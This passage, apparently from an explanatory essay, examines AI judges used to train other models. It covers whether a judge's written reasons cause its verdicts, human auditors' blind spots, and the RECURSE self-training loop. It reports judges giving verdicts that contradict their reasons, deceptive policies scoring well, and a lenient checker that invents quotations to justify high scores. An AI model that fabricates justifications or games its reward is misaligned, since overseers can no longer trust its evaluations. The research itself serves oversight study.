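Policies trained with the improved judge scored 69.1% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing requests, compared with 62.0% for those trained with the verdict-only judge. This is encouraging, but another language model assigns those scores, and the deceptive policies in the Meta and Yale experiment did very well on the same kind of test.

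Human explanations are expensive, so other developers have looked for substitutes. *R-Align* gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and a second model accepts the reasoning as consistent with a reference explanation, which can be synthetic. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no reference explanations and ranks a judge's attempts first by whether the verdict is correct and then by how well the justification supports it. Each step makes training cheaper and lets a model decide more of what counts as a good reason.

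### Whether the reasons cause the verdict

A judge's reasons could match a person's perfectly and still have no influence on its verdict. They produce the verdict only if different reasons would have led to a different verdict. A judge might instead choose an answer immediately and then write whatever supports it, and an auditor would read the same text in both cases.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. Evidently, a judge can learn to write good reasons without learning to base its verdict on them.

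The most direct test is to edit the reasoning. A researcher could change "the program fails on an empty file" to "the program handles an empty file correctly", then let the judge continue from there. If the verdict never changed, it didn't depend on that sentence. Removing the reasoning altogether is a cruder test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to give their verdicts without explaining them first. Most became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. Written reasons therefore seem to help weak judges reach consistent verdicts. They may matter less for strong judges on hard questions, where an auditor would most like to rely on them. These results measure only consistency, though, and a consistent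 judge can still be wrong.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) kept the texts the same and changed irrelevant information about them. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarising program. They first showed the labels the wrong way round, and when they corrected them, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Making the judges assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped.

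A stricter procedure reduced the changes to between 5% and 22%. The judge first had to write notes with quotations from the texts. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone and could not revise the notes. Part of this stability arises because judges under this procedure called most unlabelled pairs a tie, which is the right answer for two paraphrases and leaves fewer preferences that a label could change. The models were also small, and Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

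Another of their tests shows how reasoning can help a judge apply a mistaken standard. They padded one summary with repetitive text. Judges that answered directly moved towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and judges that went through the four criteria moved by 9 to 14. Perhaps a judge that has to score completeness mistakes padding for it.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) looks for the cause of the verdict inside the network. In 41 judges, editing the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) could flip the verdict at layers before the one where it first became readable. The median point was 58% of the way through the network. This shows where a verdict takes shape, but not whether the written reasons shaped it. Editing a written reason and tracing what changes inside the network would combine the two methods and tell an auditor much more.

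### What a human auditor adds

An auditor is also likely to miss some kinds of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people models' reasoning about moral questions, some of it with errors, and found that they noticed contradictions and invented facts more reliably than omissions. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had spotted an error. This is a problem for anyone checking a judge's standards, because a missing value shows up as an omission. The transit judge would leave out elderly residents without writing anything false about them.

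Giving people an AI assistant may not fix this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer questions outside their expertise with help from GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly. The participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

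An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results, with people and a model together outperforming either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that much of the benefit came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model gets 75% right both on those questions and on the rest. The pair scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%, better than either alone, though the person never evaluated an argument. If the model improves to 99% on both sets of questions, the same person adds only 0.2 percentage points.

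These were members of the public working with a 2023 model, and trained auditors might do better. The results still bear on amplification, which assumed that H with assistants would judge better than the assistants alone. They also suggest a different way to audit judges. Before seeing the verdict, an auditor could list the considerations that ought to matter, then check which of them the judge's reasons leave out. This would make omissions easier to see and reduce the verdict's influence on the auditor. Wang and colleagues' matching procedure does much the same automatically.

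### Judges that train on their own judgements

Human labels are limited, so developers have tried to improve judges using the judges' own output. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) trained a judge by imitation on model-generated answer pairs instead of human comparisons. *Meta-Rewarding* also had a model judge the judgements. In *RECURSE* (2026), Liu, Zhuang and colleagues point out that these methods kept some fixed outside reference, such as the synthetic pairs or a separate judge. Their method, developed at Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Meituan, removes that reference from the reward.

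In each of eight attempts, the judge reads an answer and a rubric, reasons, and decides whether the answer meets each rule. A copy of the same model, the checker, scores the reasoning in each attempt from 0 to 4, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average. The checker receives the judge's new weights after every training step.

The first design failed because the checker, like the judge, answered "yes" or "no" and the two shared weights. Training that made the judge answer "yes" more often did the same to the checker. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 while accuracy stayed at 73%. With a numerical score, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 72.4% to 78.7%.

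Even then, the improvement didn't last. The table shows how the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, performed on the rules used to monitor training and on other kinds of tests.

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard rules, with human-verified answers | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Full rubrics of the same kind | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
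| Pairs of answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

After step 130, the judge kept improving on the hard rules but got worse at everything else. The checker had become lenient and gave mediocre reasoning a 3 or 4, so the eight attempts scored alike and the scores gave the judge little to learn from. The checker also sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. The decline was much milder in the other two models that Liu and colleagues trained, one of them for only 75 steps, so the timing probably depends on the model and the settings.

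To decide when to stop, they used 100 prompts with human-verified answers that never entered the reward. Their index is

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of its scale. The checker's error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two scores, and each score can be wrong. At step 130, V was 0.742. With A at 0.737, e comes to about 0.26, so even near its best the checker was off by about one point on a scale from 0 to 4. Without the checker's part of the index, accuracy on the hard rules would have led them to stop at step 180, when two of the four outside tests had fallen below their starting level.

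Amplification relied on H and several copies of X to keep each overseer ahead of the model it trained. *RECURSE*'s checker has the same weights as the judge. Its only advantage is that it reads finished reasoning, which may be easier to criticise than to write. Nothing renews that advantage as the judge improves. The judge also learns to maximise the checker's score, whereas X in 2018 only learned to imitate its overseer, so the checker's mistakes matter more.

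Updating the checker did help. When the checker was a frozen copy of the original model, the judge peaked at 62.7% on the hard rules instead of 73.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that judge and checker have to improve together, but a fixed checker with 27 billion parameters took the judge to 73.1%. It also produced a better judge on answer pairs and summaries, though a much worse one on medical answers. So as long as a stronger outside overseer exists, it can replace some of what the loop provides.

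The loop cannot correct the standard itself. Liu and colleagues write that people remain in charge by writing the rubrics, but the rubrics in their training data came from an automatically generated collection. If a rubric for transit plans left out elderly residents, the judge and the checker would both get better at applying it as written.
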